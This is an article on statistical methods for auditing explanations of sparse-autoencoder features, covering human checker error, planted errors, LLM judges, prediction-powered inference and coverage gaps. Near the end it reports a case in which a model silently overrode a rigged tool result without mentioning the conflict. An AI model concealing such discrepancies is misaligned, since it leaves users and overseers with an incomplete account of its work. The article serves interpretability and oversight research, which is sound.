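A team may care more about correcting most of the errors than about knowing the error rate. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this. An AI system makes a series of decisions, each with a confidence score. People review every decision whose score is below a threshold and spot-check a random fraction γ of the others. The aim is to keep the share of errors that escape review close to a target α.

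The threshold moves whenever reviewers find an error. The change is

η·(1 − π − α)/π,

where η sets the size of the steps and π is the chance that the decision would be reviewed, which is 1 below the threshold and γ above it. With α = 10%, γ = 5% and η = 0.01, an error found in a spot-check raises the threshold by 0.17, so that people review more. An error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001.

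These steps balance when reviewers find 170 errors below the threshold for every one they find in a spot-check. Reviewers spot-check only one in 20 decisions above the threshold, so each error they find there suggests about 19 more that nobody reviewed. Adding the 170, the one and the 19 gives about 190 errors, of which 10% go unreviewed, matching the target.

The method works even if the confidence scores are uninformative, although people then have to review about 90% of all decisions to meet a 10% target. The researchers prove that the share of errors escaping review differs from α by at most

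(1/η + 1/γ) / (expected number of errors).

With the settings above, the numerator is 120. The escaping share would be within 0.6 percentage points of the target in a dictionary with 20,000 wrong explanations, but the formula gives no useful limit if there are only ten. The spot-checks alone would be a burden for a large dictionary, since 5% of a million explanations is 50,000. A smaller γ would reduce the work but weaken the guarantee.

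Gibbs and colleagues also offer a version for rare errors, which limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions. This is the same change as replacing recall with missed mass. It gives a strong guarantee for a long list, but a few dangerous errors can go unreviewed with little effect on the rate.

One of their experiments resembles feature labelling. Small language models wrote short descriptive codes for sentences from interviews, and the share of bad codes that escaped review stayed close to the target. However, a stronger language model stood in for the human reviewer, and the method assumes that the reviewer is always right. The experiment therefore supports the rule for choosing what to review but doesn't show how well people would review the codes.

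### When targeting helps

Targeting works well when the filter separates wrong explanations from right ones. For ordinary errors, a team can test this by comparing the error rate among flagged explanations with the rate in a random sample of the rest. When there are only a few dangerous errors, the outcome depends almost entirely on how likely the filter is to flag them. The table assumes that a million explanations contain ten dangerous errors, that the filter flags or misses each one independently, and that checkers review all 5,000 flagged explanations and 3,000 others, recognising every dangerous error they see.

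| Chance that the filter flags a dangerous error | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 0.5% (no better than a random choice) | 8% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 66% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

Even a mediocre filter makes it likely that people will find at least one dangerous error, which may be enough to prompt a wider investigation. Finding all ten requires a nearly perfect filter. It is optimistic to assume that the filter misses each error independently, because if the errors have a common cause, it may miss all of them.

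The worst case is a dangerous error that looks ordinary, like the explanation about polite phrases in business letters. A filter based on scores and wording would not flag it. If all ten errors were like this, the targeted design would have a 3% chance of finding any of them, compared with 8% for a simple random sample of 8,000. The team could not tell from its results whether the errors were of this kind.

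## What happens to the bound when human checkers make mistakes?

The bounds so far assume that every verdict is correct, but real checkers miss some wrong explanations and mark some right ones as wrong. Their sensitivity, s, is the chance that they mark a wrong explanation as wrong, and their false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that they mark a right one as wrong. Perfect checkers have s = 1 and f = 0. Even a careful checker who judges an explanation on 20 excerpts will sometimes err because those excerpts are unrepresentative. Most of the examples below use s = 0.8, which is roughly how often individual experts in the DECODE study recognised an incoherent feature.

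### The apparent error rate

A checker can mark a randomly drawn explanation as wrong for two reasons. Either the explanation is wrong and the checker notices, which has probability sp, or it is right and the checker raises a false alarm, which has probability f(1 − p). The share of explanations that checkers mark as wrong, called the apparent error rate, is therefore on average

r = sp + f(1 − p).

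Solving for p gives the true error rate:

p = (r − f)/(s − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the correction fails when s equals f. Checkers would then accept right and wrong explanations equally often, so their marks would carry no information about p.

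*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far the error rate estimated from uncorrected human verdicts is from the true rate. In the notation used here, the apparent rate is too high by f(1 − p) − (1 − s)p. With s = 0.8 and f = 2%, the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel if 10% of explanations are wrong, giving an apparent rate of 9.8%. If only 0.1% are wrong, the apparent rate is 2.08%, about twenty times the true rate.

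### Missed errors raise the number of checks

Suppose first that checkers never raise false alarms. The apparent rate is then sp, and a sample of n explanations looks clean with probability (1 − sp)ⁿ. To keep the miss risk at δ, the team needs

n ≈ ln(1/δ)/(sp),

which is 1/s times as many checks as before. With s = 0.8, ruling out an error rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence takes about 3,740 checks, all clean, instead of 2,995. A team that stopped at 2,995 would have 91% confidence. For a rate claim, this is a modest price.

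Checker mistakes weaken the existence claim more. If a list contains a single wrong explanation and one person checks the entire list, that person will miss it 20% of the time. A perfect checker could reach 95% confidence by checking 95% of the list, but a checker with this error rate cannot reach it in a single pass, even by checking the whole list.

### False alarms swamp rare errors

If checkers wrongly flag 2% of correct explanations, a plan that allows no errors will almost always fail. Even if every explanation in a dictionary were right, all 299 checks would pass only 0.2% of the time.

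Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that 0.1% of explanations are wrong, s is 0.8 and f is 2%. In a sample of 3,000, checkers will mark about 62 explanations as wrong, of which about 2 are wrong and 60 are right. The corrected estimate has a standard error of

√(r(1 − r)/n)/(s − f) = 0.26/0.78 = 0.33 percentage points,

which is more than three times the rate itself. Over a third of the time, checkers will happen to mark fewer than 60 explanations, and the corrected error rate will be negative. Reducing the standard error to a third of the true rate would take about 300,000 checks.

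The team would also have to know f very precisely. If f is 2.1% and the team assumes 2%, its estimate will be 0.13 points too high, which again is more than the rate it is trying to measure. When a team estimates s from n₁ explanations known to be wrong and f from n₀ known to be right, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ r(1 − r)/n + p²·s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/n₀ ] / (s − f)².

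Only the first term shrinks as the sample grows, so extra checks cannot remove the uncertainty about the checkers' accuracy, as Choi and colleagues note. When errors are rare, the third term contributes most of the uncertainty because (1 − p)² is close to 1.

A medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows how much uncertainty can come from estimating a checker's error rates. Of 225 pregnant women in an East African survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had found that the test detected 94% of infections and gave a false alarm for one of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About four fifths of the variance came from having tested only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. Even with an unlimited number of women in the survey, the standard error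 would have been about 3.3 points.

For rare errors, removing false alarms is therefore better than subtracting them. More careful reviewers can re-examine the 62 marked explanations, which adds only 2% to the work. If they clear 98% of the false alarms, about one will remain. Any that remain make the dictionary look worse than it is, so they cannot make the upper bound too low. The reviewers may also wrongly clear a few real errors. If they confirm 95% of the real errors marked, the sensitivity of the whole procedure is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, which is the value of s to use in the formula for missed errors.

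### What a second opinion can repair

To catch wrong explanations that the first checker passed, a second person would have to read the 2,938 unmarked explanations as well as the marked ones. If two checkers each have s = 0.8 and make errors independently, both will miss a wrong explanation 4% of the time, so their combined sensitivity is 0.96.

For a claim about the error rate, having a second person check an explanation someone has already read is a poor use of their time. A second reading raises the chance of catching an error in that explanation by 0.16, while a first reading of a new explanation has a 0.8 chance of catching an error if there is one. Second readings make more sense when no unread explanations are left, for example when people have already checked all 50 that mention deception.

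The gain also depends on the slips being independent. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, devised a way to test this for one person at a time. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls, and saw every display twice. The share of targets missed both times should equal the product of the two miss rates if misses are random, or the smaller of the two rates if people always miss the same targets. With clear white letters on a plain background, nearly all misses were random. When the letters varied in contrast against a noisy background, people missed some targets at random and repeatedly missed the faint ones.

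The same calculation can compare two checkers on explanations known to be wrong. Let P₁ and P₂ be the shares that each checker misses and P₁₂ the share that both miss. The share that neither can recognise is

d = (P₁₂ − P₁·P₂)/(1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂).

Suppose two checkers each miss 20 of 100 wrong explanations. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss about four of the same explanations. If they both miss 12 instead, then d, the share of wrong explanations in a blind spot common to both checkers, is about 11%, assuming they miss the rest independently. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot could raise the combined sensitivity, the share of wrong explanations caught by at least one checker, to 89% at most.

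Discussion between checkers has the same limit, because it usually starts from a disagreement and so skips explanations that everyone passes. Similar overall error rates are also weak evidence that checkers agree. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) had two language models judge the same 120 conversations for deception. The models' overall rates differed by two percentage points, but they gave different verdicts on 26 conversations.

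Some wrong explanations may look right to every checker. The feature described as polite phrases in business letters might have one, if none of the excerpts on file shows the model withholding anything. For such explanations s is zero, and no sample can bound their number, because even checkers who read the whole dictionary would give the same verdicts whether it contained none of these errors or a thousand. An average sensitivity of 0.8 can hide this problem, since it could mean that checkers catch any error 80% of the time, or that they always catch four fifths of errors and never catch the rest.

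### People miss rare targets more often

Sensitivity may also fall as errors become rarer. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched for targets in pictures somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to the summary in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013). Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep finding nothing give up each search sooner. If the sensitivity of people checking explanations fell as much, from 0.93 to 0.70, ruling out an error rate of 0.1% would take about 4,300 clean checks instead of 3,200.

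In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 people who looked for a tool among photographs of other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a target | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, correction possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

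In many of the misses, people had seen the tool but had already pressed "absent". An undo button is an easy way to let checkers correct such mistakes. It may help less with difficult judgments. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites later work in which the chance to correct had only a marginal effect when the search was hard.

People may miss extremely rare targets much more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of an airport-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. With a sensitivity of 0.27, ruling out an error rate of 0.1% would take about 11,100 clean checks.

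These figures probably overstate the effect for explanations. People in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment answered in under three seconds on average, while checking an explanation can take most of a minute, which is closer to the 30 to 90 seconds radiologists spend on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners missed targets more often when they were rare.

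The cause of the misses affects what a team can do about them. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Their reluctance increased more when they learned after every answer whether they had been right. The size of the increase is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger increases, which may indicate publication bias.

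Checkers of explanations normally get no such feedback, since nobody knows the right answer. They could even drift the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback and began to put more borderline items into one category as it became rare. In a spot-check, this drift would raise f, but the second review can correct the increase.

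### Seeing the machine's answer first

A checker who reads the explanation before the excerpts may see what it suggests. Someone told that a feature responds to legal language can find something vaguely legal in many newspaper excerpts. In one experiment, 112 professional airport screeners missed more knives when a simulated detector highlighted the wrong part of a bag. The screeners were checking luggage rather than text, so it is hard to predict how large a similar effect would be for explanations, but it would lower s in every check and could affect all checkers alike.

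One precaution is to have checkers read excerpts with the active tokens marked and write down any pattern they see before reading the explanation. Another is to have them use the explanation to predict which unmarked excerpts activate the feature. A vague explanation then leads to wrong predictions, but it might easily pass if checkers were asked whether it seems to fit.

Checkers should not know an explanation's automated score, whether a filter flagged it, or what other checkers decided. The team also has to write down beforehand how much evidence justifies marking an explanation as wrong. When Fogliato and colleagues changed only this standard for a language model judging deception, the share of conversations it passed rose from about 80% to above 90%. Requiring less evidence raises both s and f. If reviewers will re-examine every marked explanation, the first checkers should mark anything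 doubtful.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted errors

A team can measure s by mixing explanations it knows are wrong into the sample and counting how many the checkers mark. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. The team has to put the planted explanations into the ordinary work without announcing them. If it measured s in a separate test where half the explanations were wrong, checkers would expect errors and probably catch more of them than in the real check.

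Planted errors that are easy to spot inflate the estimate of how often checkers catch mistakes. If the team gives a feature the explanation of another feature picked at random, almost anyone will notice. Better plants are real errors from earlier checks, or correct explanations made slightly too broad or too narrow, then tested against the feature's recorded activity to confirm that they are wrong.

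The number of errors to plant depends on how precisely the team needs to know s. If checkers find 80 of 100 planted errors, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. Estimating s to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes about 246 planted errors. But the upper bound on the error rate requires only a lower limit for s, and the team can split its 5% miss risk between the two steps. In the table, 1% covers the chance that the true s is below the limit, and 4% covers the chance that a bad dictionary produces a clean sample. Each row assumes that checkers find 80% of the planted errors and no other errors.

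| Planted errors | Lower limit for s | Clean checks to rule out an error rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 5,100 |
| 100 | 69% | 4,700 |
| 200 | 73% | 4,400 |
| 400 | 75% | 4,300 |
| s known to be 80% | 80% | 3,700 |

Checkers have to read the plants too, so total work is lowest with about 200 to 300 plants. If reviewers re-examine marked explanations, the plants must also go through that stage so that the measured s describes the whole procedure.

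Two hundred planted errors among 4,400 sampled explanations would make about 4% of the work wrong, far more than the real error rate. This helps because checkers who expect a certain kind of error look harder for all errors of that kind, real or planted. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, people found 68.7% of rare targets normally and 74.4% when the researchers had added trials with known targets. The improvement was mostly for the kind of target that appeared most often in the added trials. In another experiment, people searched for two kinds of target but the added trials contained only one, and they got no better at finding the other.

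Planted errors can therefore make a spot-check's measured s too high. Checkers who get used to planted explanations that are too broad will look for breadth, and may do no better on an explanation that leaves out a rare but important use of the feature. A team can vary the plants, calculate s separately for each kind, and use the lowest value for the bound. Each kind then needs about the full number of plants given in the table. This method still covers only the kinds of error the team thought to plant.

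## Can an automated judge make a few human checks go further?

People can check a few thousand explanations at most, while an automated judge can score a whole dictionary. The judge makes mistakes, so the share of explanations it marks as wrong is a poor estimate of the true error rate. But if people and the judge both score the same random sample, the team can estimate how far off the judge is and correct its figure for the whole dictionary. The examples below again treat people's verdicts as correct, and s and f now stand for the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

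### Correcting the judge's average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining a few trusted labels with many automated ones. For an error rate, the estimate is

p̂ = J + (h − j),

where J is the share of the whole list that the judge marks as wrong, h is the share of the sample that people mark as wrong, and j is the share of the sample that the judge marks as wrong. The difference h − j estimates the correction that the judge's figure needs. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

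Suppose that 10% of 100,000 explanations are wrong, and that the judge has s = 0.8 and f = 5%, so it marks 12.5% of the list. People check a random sample of 1,000 explanations and, by chance, find 110 wrong ones instead of the expected 100. The judge marks 132 of the same 1,000. The corrected estimate is 12.5% + (11.0% − 13.2%) = 10.3%, which is closer to the truth than the 11.0% from the human checks alone. The judge helps here because it marked a larger share of the sample than of the whole list, which suggests that the sample contained too many wrong explanations.

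When the judge has scored the whole list, the variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(human verdict − judge's verdict) / n.

The difference for each explanation is 0 if people and the judge agree and 1 or −1 otherwise, so its variance is close to the share of explanations on which they disagree. In the example, this variance is 0.064, compared with p(1 − p) = 0.09 for human verdicts alone. The standard error falls from 0.95 to 0.80 percentage points, as if people had checked 1,400 explanations instead of 1,000.

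*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the judge:

p̂ = h + λ·(J − j).

With λ = 0 the estimate ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it is the same as before. The best value in the example is 0.62, which lowers the standard error to 0.70 points. The 1,000 checks are then worth about 1,860. In general, the best λ multiplies the value of the human checks by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the human verdicts and the judge's:

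ρ² = p(1 − p)·(s − f)² / (r(1 − r)),

with r the share of the list that the judge marks as wrong. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) turns this into a rule of thumb: the number of human checks needed falls by the fraction ρ². Here ρ² is 0.46, so about 540 checks with the judge are as good as 1,000 without it.

### A bad judge saves nothing but does no harm

The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. If the judge accepts every explanation, J and j are both zero, and the estimate is the human error rate in the sample. If the judge tosses a coin for each explanation, the original formula is still right on average, but its standard error in the example almost doubles, to 1.84 points. A well-chosen λ would be close to zero and would avoid this increase. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed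 λ, even when the judge is biased.

The method needs the human sample to be random and the judge to be independent of the human labels used to correct it. If a team trains its judge on the same labels, the judge will look better on the sample than on the rest of the list, and the correction will be too small. The team could set some labels aside for training. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a method that uses the labels for both training and correction, which gives more precise estimates than setting some aside.

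How much a judge reduces the number of human checks needed depends heavily on how common errors are. The table shows the reduction at the best λ for two judges that both catch 80% of wrong explanations.

| True error rate | Fewer human checks, f = 5% | Fewer human checks, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59% | 70% |
| 10% | 46% | 69% |
| 1% | 10% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% |

When errors are rare, most of the explanations that the judge marks as wrong are actually correct, so its marks provide little information about the true error rate. A judge is therefore most useful for measuring the error rate of a mediocre dictionary, and is almost no help in showing that a very good one has an error rate below 0.1%.

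The textbook confidence interval is also unreliable when errors are rare, with or without a judge. Suppose that people and the judge agree that all 300 explanations in a sample are right, and that the judge marks 0.2% of the whole list as wrong. The formula gives an estimated error rate of 0.2% with a standard error of zero, although the judge may be missing errors that the sample did not include. When the sample contains few or no errors, the Clopper-Pearson bound on the human verdicts is safer.

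### Direct checks against a calibrated judge

Choi and colleagues compared direct human checking with a different way of using a judge. Human checks serve only to measure the judge's s and f, and the team then applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to the judge's verdicts on the whole list. In the symbols used here, and assuming that judging costs nothing, the number of human checks for a direct audit divided by the number for a judge-assisted audit of equal precision is

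p(1 − p)·(s − f)² / [(1 − p)·√(f(1 − f)) + p·√(s(1 − s))]².

The judge saves human work if this ratio is above 1. The ratio depends mainly on the gap s − f, because it grows with the square of that gap. High accuracy does not guarantee a large gap. For example, if 2% of explanations are wrong, a judge that accepts every explanation is 98% accurate but has a gap of zero.

Choi and colleagues tested the formula on multiple-choice questions with known answers, which stood in for human verdicts. Each of eight language models judged the answers of the other seven, giving 56 pairs. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in text, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairs. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, it did so in none. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking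 directly. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, which cut the labels needed by 31% even though the judge's accuracy was only slightly higher, at 89%. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 flagged 60% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, a gap of 0.44.

Even these results somewhat overstate the judge's benefit, because the calculation assumes that the team already has right and wrong examples in the ideal proportion. If 1% of explanations are wrong, finding 100 wrong ones for calibration would take about 10,000 human checks. The judge also costs money to run. For the six successful pairs, the human-label price above which judging paid off ranged from 9 cents to $21.55.

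The result of six out of 56 does not cover every way of using a judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with a large random sample of human labels, prediction-powered inference always has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. The correction uses the human labels only to measure the judge's accuracy, not to estimate the error rate directly. For the judge in the earlier example (s = 0.8, f = 5%, with 10% of explanations wrong), the formula of Choi and colleagues gives a ratio of 0.91, so using the judge would slightly increase the human work. With prediction-powered inference, the same judge reduces the human work by 46%.

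Neither method makes up for a weak judge. Chen and colleagues also estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, using human labels for a tenth of 414 to 494 comparisons. The gap s − f for their judges was between 0.14 and 0.46. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is nearly useless for a rate between 0 and 1, while those from the tuned prediction-powered method were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. But by the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges do not seem to have saved any human labelling.

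### A judge no better than the explainer

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no other unbiased method can beat the factor 1/(1 − ρ²), given a random sample of human labels and a judge that gives only right-or-wrong verdicts. It also shows that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than that of the model under evaluation. Such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

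For explanations, the model under evaluation is the explainer, and its score is 1 − p. The condition therefore holds if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the explainer. Suppose 1% of explanations are wrong, and the judge marks all of these as wrong, plus an equal number of right ones. It judges 99% of the list correctly and never misses an error, but it multiplies the value of the human checks by only 1.98. If 0.1% of explanations are wrong, a judge has to be right more than 99.9% of the time for the limit not to apply. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to judges that make fewer mistakes than the model they evaluate. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, for example, the largest possible factor is four.

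In the experiments, the factor stayed below two in nearly all cases and was often much lower. It clearly exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little.

The limit may not apply to explanations, because judging one can be easier than writing it. A judge that predicts activations has a test that the explainer lacked, because a computer compares its predictions with the recorded activations. A team can find out whether this makes the judge accurate enough only by comparing its verdicts with human ones.

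The team can also use the scores only to form strata, without correcting the judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro by the model's stated confidence and sampled 200 in proportion to the size of each group. The typical error was 2.46 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample, which is equivalent to needing about a fifth fewer labels. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample organized by scores, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile.

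### DECODE: spreading a few labels over a dictionary

Kim and colleagues took another approach with DECODE, a tool that trains a classifier on a few human labels and uses it to label everything else. Three experts used it separately on the 16,384 features of one dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. Each feature came with 20 excerpts, explanations by three language models, and nine automated scores.

The experts first looked for pairs of similar features that split one concept arbitrarily. For the remaining features, they decided whether the explanations were adequate. When an explanation was inadequate, they said whether the explainers had missed a pattern in the wording, missed a pattern in the context, or had nothing coherent to describe. DECODE recommended which cases to look at, starting with typical ones, then those the classifier was least confident about, and finally those on which several classifiers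 disagreed.

The experts gave 138, 167 and 168 labels in about two hours each, and the classifier extended them to the whole dictionary. The overall results were similar across the three sessions, with 45 to 51% of features well explained and 43 to 46% lacking any coherent pattern. Results for rarer faults varied much more between experts. One expert found three features whose explanations missed a pattern in the wording, and the classifier extended that label to 70 features. Another expert found six, and the classifier extended the label to 1,187.

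Agreement between pairs of experts was moderate to substantial. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. The evidence is limited because only 33 features received final labels from more than one expert.

Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on the 233 features with reference labels, all of which at least one expert had labelled by hand. They reported macro-F1, the average of the F1-scores for the five categories.

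| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Experts' own labels | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Labels spread by the classifier | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| One expert's full session, both kinds together | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Rule based on automated measures only | 0.36 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The classifier lost most of what the experts had contributed, so a full session was barely better than no expert at all. The combined group's 0.62 doesn't show that this problem is solved, because it covers only 233 features, each of which someone in the group had labeled by hand. It doesn't cover the other 16,151 features, which had only the classifier's labels.

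The experts were nevertheless much better at recognising features with no coherent pattern, most of which the automated rule had accepted as well explained. They also noticed problems that no score for a single explanation could reveal. For example, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both explanations were accurate, and the arbitrary division became visible only when an expert compared the two features. But the experts recognised only 55 to 75% of the well-explained features, while the rule recognised 84%. One expert read a summary of the machine's explanations before looking at the excerpts, and later had to reverse three verdicts.

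One co-author settled the reference labels with a language model's help. They are a weak standard, partly because they rest on the same evidence the experts had seen. Two of the five categories contained only 16 and 11 features, but each counts for a fifth of the macro-F1. The classifier probably does better on ordinary features than on the ambiguous ones the tool was more likely to show. Nobody checked a random sample of the classifier's labels, so the size of the difference is unknown.

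### Why actively chosen labels give no bound

DECODE's recommendations are sensible for training a classifier, but they don't support a bound on the dictionary's error rate. A bound requires every feature to have a known chance of selection. DECODE shows experts the top-ranked features, so a feature on which all the classifiers are confidently wrong may have no chance of appearing. The experts would see the same features and give the same labels whether there were ten such mistakes or thousands.

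A team can let earlier results influence each feature's chance of being picked for labeling and still keep a statistical guarantee, as long as it records those chances, keeps them above zero, and weights the results accordingly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods assume earlier results don't affect selection, but cites recent extensions that drop this assumption.

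A simpler remedy is to add a random sample at the end, as one of the experts suggested. If the experts check 300 randomly chosen features and disagree with the classifier on 60, they can state with 95% confidence that it is wrong on less than about 24% of the dictionary. At 50 seconds per check, this adds about four hours of work. The team can also use the classifier as the judge in prediction-powered inference, provided that they stop training it before the random check.

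### Knockoff tests

Some statistical guarantees about features need no human verdicts on explanations. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tests which features carry information about a film review's label, positive or negative. It creates an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the labels. A statistical model tries to predict the labels from the features and their copies, and the test selects a feature only if it is sufficiently more useful than its copy. How often copies outperform their originals indicates how often features outperform their copies by chance.

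The test selected 129 of the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The target false discovery rate was 10%, meaning that over repeated use, on average, at most 10% of the selected features would have no real association with the labels. The guarantee assumes that the copies imitate the features correctly. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution, which is a doubtful fit for sparse features, since they are zero most of the time.

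The test doesn't use the features' explanations, so it cannot show that an explanation is true. A feature could pass because it responds to insults, even if its published explanation describes it as punctuation. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge could also fail despite having a perfect explanation. The method limits false discoveries but not how many real associations it misses, so it does not support Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the features examined carry no relevant signal.

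### Errors that the explainer and the judge share

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the explainer. This is a risk when one model does both jobs, as in the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues. In DECODE, too, the Llama model that wrote one of each feature's three explanations also judged all three. Suppose 10% of explanations are wrong and f is still 5%, but shared mistakes lower the judge's sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.4. Prediction-powered inference remains valid, but the saving in human checks drops from 46% to 14%.

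Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied judges that had to pick the better of two responses. Its main group of ten judges used five small open-weight models, each with two prompts. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. By the same formula as the design effect, the ten judges provided as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges.

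Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small open-weight models, so a mixed group contained more independent information. Even so, a majority vote of the three leading models was more accurate than one of the mixed group of eleven (93.3% against 91.5%).

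Other studies also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models as judges with models built specifically for making decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. None of these studies covered explanations of features, so the size of the correlation there is uncertain.

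Human checks of a random sample can correct for errors that the explainer and the judge share, but only if the checkers recognise them. Prediction-powered inference estimates the error rate the checkers would have found by checking the whole list, so it leaves out any errors they would overlook.

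## What can make a sound guarantee lapse?

An upper bound on the share of wrong explanations applies to one fixed list of explanations, one test of what counts as wrong, and one random sample. It stops being valid if the list changes, or if the team chooses the test or the sample after seeing results. If the list leaves out much of what the model does, readers can learn little about the model from the bound, even when people judge every sampled explanation correctly.

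### Activity that no feature covers

A sparse autoencoder only approximates a list of activations x, and leaves a remainder e(x) that its features fail to rebuild. This remainder has no entry in the dictionary and no explanation, so no random draw can pick it. Researchers report its size through the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average squared length of e(x)) / (average squared distance of x from its mean),

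which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues reached at least 0.65, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Natural language autoencoders, the newer method that writes a text for each single activation, have a similar gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report values of 0.6 to 0.8 for theirs, so 20 to 40% of the variance is missing from the texts.

These percentages measure the size of the gap, not its importance. Frequent, strong activity makes up most of the variance, so a dictionary could explain 99% of the variance and still miss a signal that appears in one conversation in a million.

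An auditor can also have a correct explanation for every relevant feature and still misunderstand how the features work together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The tool was rigged to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. One of the features involved stood for numbers ending in 91 and another for numbers ending in 92. Both descriptions can be right whether the model overlooked the tool's result or noticed it and didn't mention it. The researchers had to trace how the features influenced the reply to find that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer more than on the tool's. A spot-check of the two explanations would not have tested this account.

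### Are features the right units?

A bound for one dictionary would matter less if another dictionary of the same layer contained quite different features. Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025 that this can happen even when two sparse autoencoders differ only in their random starting values.

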